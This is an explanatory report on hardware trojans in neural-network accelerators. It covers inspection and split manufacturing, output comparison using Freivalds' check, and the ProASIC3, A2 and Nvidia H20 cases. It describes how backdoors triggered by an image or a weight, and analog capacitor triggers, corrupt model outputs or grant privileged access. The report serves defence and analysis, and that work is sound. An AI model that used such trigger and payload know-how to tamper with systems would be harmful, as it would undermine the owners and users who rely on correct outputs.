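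The inspection destroys the chip, so the inspector has to assume that the remaining chips are the same. This is reasonable if the foundry printed them all from the same masks, but less so if someone swapped a few chips during transport. If 1% of the chips in a delivery were counterfeit, an inspector who examined ten at random would miss all of them about 90% of the time. X-ray methods can leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues say these methods either need a particle accelerator as a light source or produce less detailed pictures.

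A foundry can also change the chemical treatment of transistors without changing their shape. Special microscopy can reveal some of these changes, though using it on a whole chip would be expensive. A dishonest designer can defeat imaging more easily, because the trojan is in both the layout and the chip, so the two match. Puschner and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every step before manufacture is free of tampering.

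### Making tampering harder

Split manufacturing is meant to keep the foundry from learning enough about the chip to insert a targeted trojan. One foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second, trusted foundry adds the upper layers. The first foundry sees the gates but not all the connections between them, so it has trouble identifying, for example, the wires that carry the score for "stop".

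The protection depends on how much an attacker can infer from the visible part. Layout software places connected gates close together to keep wires short, which helps an attacker guess the missing connections. The regular structure of an accelerator provides further clues. An attacker who only wants to damage random calculations may not need to know the missing connections.

Split manufacturing looks better suited to chips that store their weights in the upper wiring, like the design by Liu, Chen and colleagues, because the factory that makes the transistors would not learn the model. The second factory would see every weight and could change them, so the owner would have to trust it completely. It would also need wafers from the first factory and equipment that can align new layers with the existing ones. No one has tested split manufacturing against any of the accelerator trojans described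 so far.

Other precautions are cheaper. Dorschel and colleagues recommend restricting access to the layout file, logging every change to it, and protecting it from changes on its way to the foundry. These steps help against an outsider who intercepts the file or an employee without authorisation. Logic locking hides part of the design from the foundry, though a wrong key can itself act as a trojan.

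All these measures protect a clean design from people who handle it later. If the designer or an IP vendor has already put a trojan into the design, the measures will preserve the trojan too.

### Running the model on a second device

A dishonest designer is the hardest attacker to detect because inspectors usually rely on material that the designer provides. That material may include the specification a verification engineer uses to derive the properties to prove.

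The owner of a neural network accelerator can check its output without a reference from the designer, because the input, the weights and the model's arithmetic determine the correct result. The owner can calculate that result on another device, and every class score should match apart from rounding differences.

Unlike testing in advance, comparing outputs during normal use does not require the owner to guess the trigger. Whether the trigger is a sticker or the billionth image, the devices' outputs will differ when the trojan changes a result. The comparison would also expose *HAMLOCK*'s split backdoor, since the altered weights give the normal answer on trusted hardware. It would miss an ordinary weight backdoor if both devices ran the same altered model, because they would give the same wrong answer.

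Running every input twice doubles the computation, so an owner might rerun only a random 1% of inputs. If a trojan altered every result, this check would have a 95% chance of detecting it within about 300 images, or ten seconds at 30 images a second. But an attacker who needs only one wrong answer would escape detection 99% of the time.

Freivalds' algorithm, a quick way to check matrix multiplication, can make it practical to check every input. Most of a network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. After the accelerator returns C as the product of A and B, the owner picks a list r of random zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. If C is wrong, the check detects the error at least half the time, so the chance of missing it in 20 rounds, each with a new r, is less than one in a million.

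Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes about a billion multiply-and-add operations, while 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million, or 6% as many. Using a trusted copy of the weights also lets the check detect weights that the accelerator has swapped. But the trusted device needs the inputs and outputs of each multiplication, and a closed accelerator may not provide them. Rounding errors also complicate the check if the chip uses floating-point numbers.

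Comparing the outputs of two devices cannot detect a trojan that leaves the outputs unchanged, such as one that leaks the weights through a device's wireless transmissions. If the outputs differ, the owner would need a third device to decide which one is wrong. The cause may also be in the weights instead of either device, as in Möller and colleagues' GPU experiments. A car might also have to act before the comparison was finished.

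The second device also has to be independent of the first. If both contain the same tampered IP core, or the same malicious compiler was used for both, they may make the same mistake at the same time. Buying from two brands does not guarantee independence, since Broadcom, for example, reuses its own logic in chips for different customers. An ordinary processor running simple, separately written code would be slower but less likely to share a trojan with the accelerator.

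## Evidence from manufactured chips and reported incidents

The accelerator trojans described so far existed only in simulations, design files or FPGAs, and researchers made all of them. *HAMLOCK* acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" in deep-learning accelerators. The precedents it cites come from other kinds of chip, and the best known is a backdoor in an FPGA.

### Hidden access in a military-grade FPGA

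In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel had developed and the California company Microsemi sold at the time. Their web searches indicated that customers used it in weapons, flight control and nuclear power plants. The chip stores its circuit configuration in its own memory, and the manufacturer said nobody could read the configuration out. Anyone who could read it could copy the customer's design.

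The researchers sent undocumented commands through JTAG, a standard port for testing chips, and measured the chip's power use while it responded. One function required a 128-bit key. They recovered the key in about a day with a sensitive measuring technique of their own, and estimated that conventional equipment would have needed about 2,000 years. With the key, they could access the configuration and rewrite protected memory.

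SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip* reports that Microsemi said it could neither confirm nor deny the finding because the researchers had not given it the technical details. Microsemi described the function as an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. It said that it disabled this facility in every chip it shipped, and that only a customer's own passcode could re-enable it.

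The researchers replied that their technique could extract the passcode too, and that one key worked in all chips of four product families. They also said Microsemi did not tell customers about a fuse they had to set to get full protection. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) quotes both replies.

#### Backdoor or test feature?

Skorobogatov and Woods found traces of the function in Actel's own design software. This is good evidence that the company built it in deliberately, but little evidence of why. The researchers called it a backdoor because it bypassed the protection of customers' designs, which an ordinary test command should not do. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed it was the factory test interface.

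Early headlines blamed a Chinese factory. Skorobogatov denies having made that accusation, although he had described the chip in his summary as American and "manufactured in China". Robert Graham, a security researcher, criticised both sides in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012). He thought the researchers had found a real and important way to steal designs, which Microsemi ignored in its reply, but that they had no grounds for bringing up China.

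If a function appears in the designer's software, the factory probably did not add it. A test interface that the designer left in a chip is a hardware trojan in the strict sense only if someone intended to misuse it. Customers face much the same problem either way, because they cannot remove the interface without replacing the chip.

The case bears only indirectly on neural networks. Someone who can rewrite an FPGA's configuration could replace a clean accelerator with a tampered one. Microsemi pointed out that Skorobogatov and Woods had to connect their equipment to the chip's pins. The two researchers warned that an attack over a network might also be possible but did not demonstrate one.

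### A2: a trojan in a manufactured processor

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) tested what a dishonest foundry could do by adding a trojan to the OR1200, an open-source processor, and having the chip made in a 65-nanometre process. They assumed an attacker who receives the finished layout and cannot enlarge the chip or move its parts. Working cells usually fill only 60% to 70% of a layout because the wires need room, so there is empty space for a trojan. The trojan still fit in this chip, where they had filled 80% of the layout.

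Many trojans count events with digital logic, which takes dozens or hundreds of gates. A2 instead uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, the capacitor gains some charge, which then slowly leaks away. If the wire switches often enough, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and the trojan activates.

Suppose each switch raises the capacitor's voltage by a tenth of the difference between that voltage and a 1-volt supply. Without leakage, the voltage would be 0.1 volts after one switch, 0.19 after two and 0.52 after seven, so reaching a threshold of 0.5 volts would take seven switches. If the switches are far apart, the charge leaks away between them and the voltage never reaches the threshold. The trojan therefore resets itself, unlike a digital counter, which keeps its count until something clears it.

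The payload changes the single bit that determines whether the running program has full control of the processor. An attacker triggers it by running an unprivileged program that rapidly repeats an unusual operation, such as dividing by zero.

The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. None of the five ordinary programs run at the same temperatures triggered it. Five programs are a small sample of what a processor might run in years of use, but few programs would repeatedly divide by zero, as the trigger requires.

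#### How little the foundry has to change

A digital version of the trojan needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometres. The smaller of the two capacitor triggers measures about 6.4 by 2 micrometres, roughly a thirtieth of that area. In simulations, a trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts, while the chip drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts when running the ordinary programs. The power measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction, so the trigger's share would be too small to distinguish from that variation.

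The trojan also delayed the signal on the chosen wire by about a picosecond. The paper gives this as 0.33% of a clock cycle, but with a cycle of 4 nanoseconds it is closer to 0.03%.

A2 is strong evidence that a tiny change made at a foundry can work in real silicon despite ordinary variation between chips, but it is weaker evidence that a foundry employee could carry out the whole attack. Yang and colleagues chose the processor and produced the layout themselves, so they knew what each signal did. An employee would first have to reconstruct the circuit from the shapes in the layout. The researchers explain how this might be done, and they found the right bit in a netlist without meaningful names.

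A2 adds a cell that is missing from the designer's layout, so the imaging method that Puschner and colleagues tested might find it.

Nobody has shown that the A2 attack would work in a neural accelerator. Its trigger would need a wire that rarely switches when the accelerator processes ordinary pictures but switches rapidly when it processes a chosen one. The payload is harder to transfer, because few single bits in an accelerator have as much effect as the one A2 changes. The ordinary processor that sends the model to the accelerator might be an easier target. An attacker with full control of that processor could swap the weights and tamper with the program that checks their hash.

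### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The most prominent accusation against an AI chip concerns the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July. The regulator asked the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and to submit supporting material.

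The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips as mature. It also referred to US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, later alleged that a hardware backdoor could shut the chips down remotely, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

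Nvidia denied all of this. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. It distinguished such a switch from optional monitoring and repair software, which customers control.

#### What the two sides published

The regulator's case, as reported, relied on experts' statements and lawmakers' demands, and included no suspicious circuit or measurement. A proposal to require tracking is weak evidence that a chip already has it. Nvidia's post contains a denial and policy arguments, but no design files or results from an outside inspection. Notebookcheck's *China-linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips* (2025) described the main claims as contested and technical disclosures as still pending.

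The denial would be difficult to prove, because inspectors would need to examine the design and the software that runs on the chips, and check that the manufactured chips matched the design. The accusation should be easier to prove, since a single demonstration of a remote shutdown would be enough.

In August 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). But by January 2026, China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy another Nvidia chip, the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Reuters described the change as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against support for its own industry. Neither decision settles whether the H20 contained a backdoor.

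In November 2026, Congress was considering the American proposal, the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia staff told him they could implement the tracking. His account supports the regulator's view that tracking is feasible but does not show that the H20 had any such function.

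#### Tracking and shutdown compared with wrong answers

The reported allegations were about locating or disabling the chip, not changing a network's outputs. A chip can report its location and still compute F(x, W) correctly for every input. The trojans in the accelerator studies mostly leave the chip running but make some of its outputs wrong.

| Function | Effect on answers | Connection needed | What the owner might notice |
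|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | None | A way to send signals out | Unexplained transmissions |
| Remote shutdown | No answers at all | A way to receive the command | The chip stops working |
| Trojan triggered by a picture | Some wrong answers | None beyond the normal input | Different answers from a second device |

Keeping the chip on an isolated network can block most tracking and remote commands, but not a trojan triggered by a sticker on a road sign.

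The Chip Security Act also concerns chip location. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) requires a way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and on-site audits are one option. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches. A hardware tracking mechanism would still add circuitry that the owner has to trust, and a flaw in it could give an attacker access to the chip.

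### Why confirmed cases are missing

Attackers may rarely use hardware trojans because they have easier options. Changing a model file or a compiler requires no accomplice in a chip company, and the attacker can do it after learning which model the victim uses. A trojan in an ASIC has to be ready before manufacture and cannot be removed afterwards. If every chip made from the same masks contains the trojan, every customer has physical evidence of the attack.

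But trojans could also be present unnoticed. Skorobogatov wrote in about 2011 that there was no affordable or quick way to check whether a manufacturer had altered a chip. He was seeking funding for his own scanning technique, so he had a reason to stress the problem, but imaging a large modern chip is still slow and destructive. Milos Prvulovic, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Communications of the ACM that even most security researchers had never questioned whether hardware was sound.

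The FPGA case shows how long a hidden function can go unreported. Actel was advertising the chip in 2007, five years before Skorobogatov and Woods published their finding. They discovered the function because they chose that chip and spent two weeks scanning it. They searched for hidden commands on a test port, a method that would probably miss a trojan triggered by a particular image.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against trojans if someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose an owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain type of accelerator contains a trojan. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding it, the lack of a reported discovery should lower the owner's estimate to about 1%. If they had a 5% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. For most accelerators, the chance of detection is probably closer to 5%, because so few people look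 inside them.

The two explanations predict different things. If trojans are rare, inspectors who check more chips should keep finding them clean, and investigators should trace most sabotage of AI systems to altered files, software or stolen passwords. Hardware attacks should appear first against well-protected targets, such as military systems, where easier methods no longer work, and should become more common as owners get better at checking their models.

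If trojans are common but unnoticed, wider inspection should uncover them, often years after the chips went on sale. Some owners should also see errors that recur on one type of chip and disappear when the same model runs on another type. A lack of such errors would be only weak evidence against trojans, because a dormant trojan causes no errors.

Rarity is the more convincing explanation in the case of trojans that produce a chosen wrong answer, because the attacker usually needs to know the model and have access to the chip's design or manufacture. It is less convincing for undocumented access like that found in the ProASIC3. Such access works whatever the customer runs on the chip, and it can begin as an ordinary test feature.

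Published inspections of commercial accelerators would help settle the question, even if they found nothing. If inspectors examined 300 randomly chosen designs with a method that never missed a trojan and found none, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of designs contained one. However, an attacker targeting a single customer might tamper with only a few chips in a production run.
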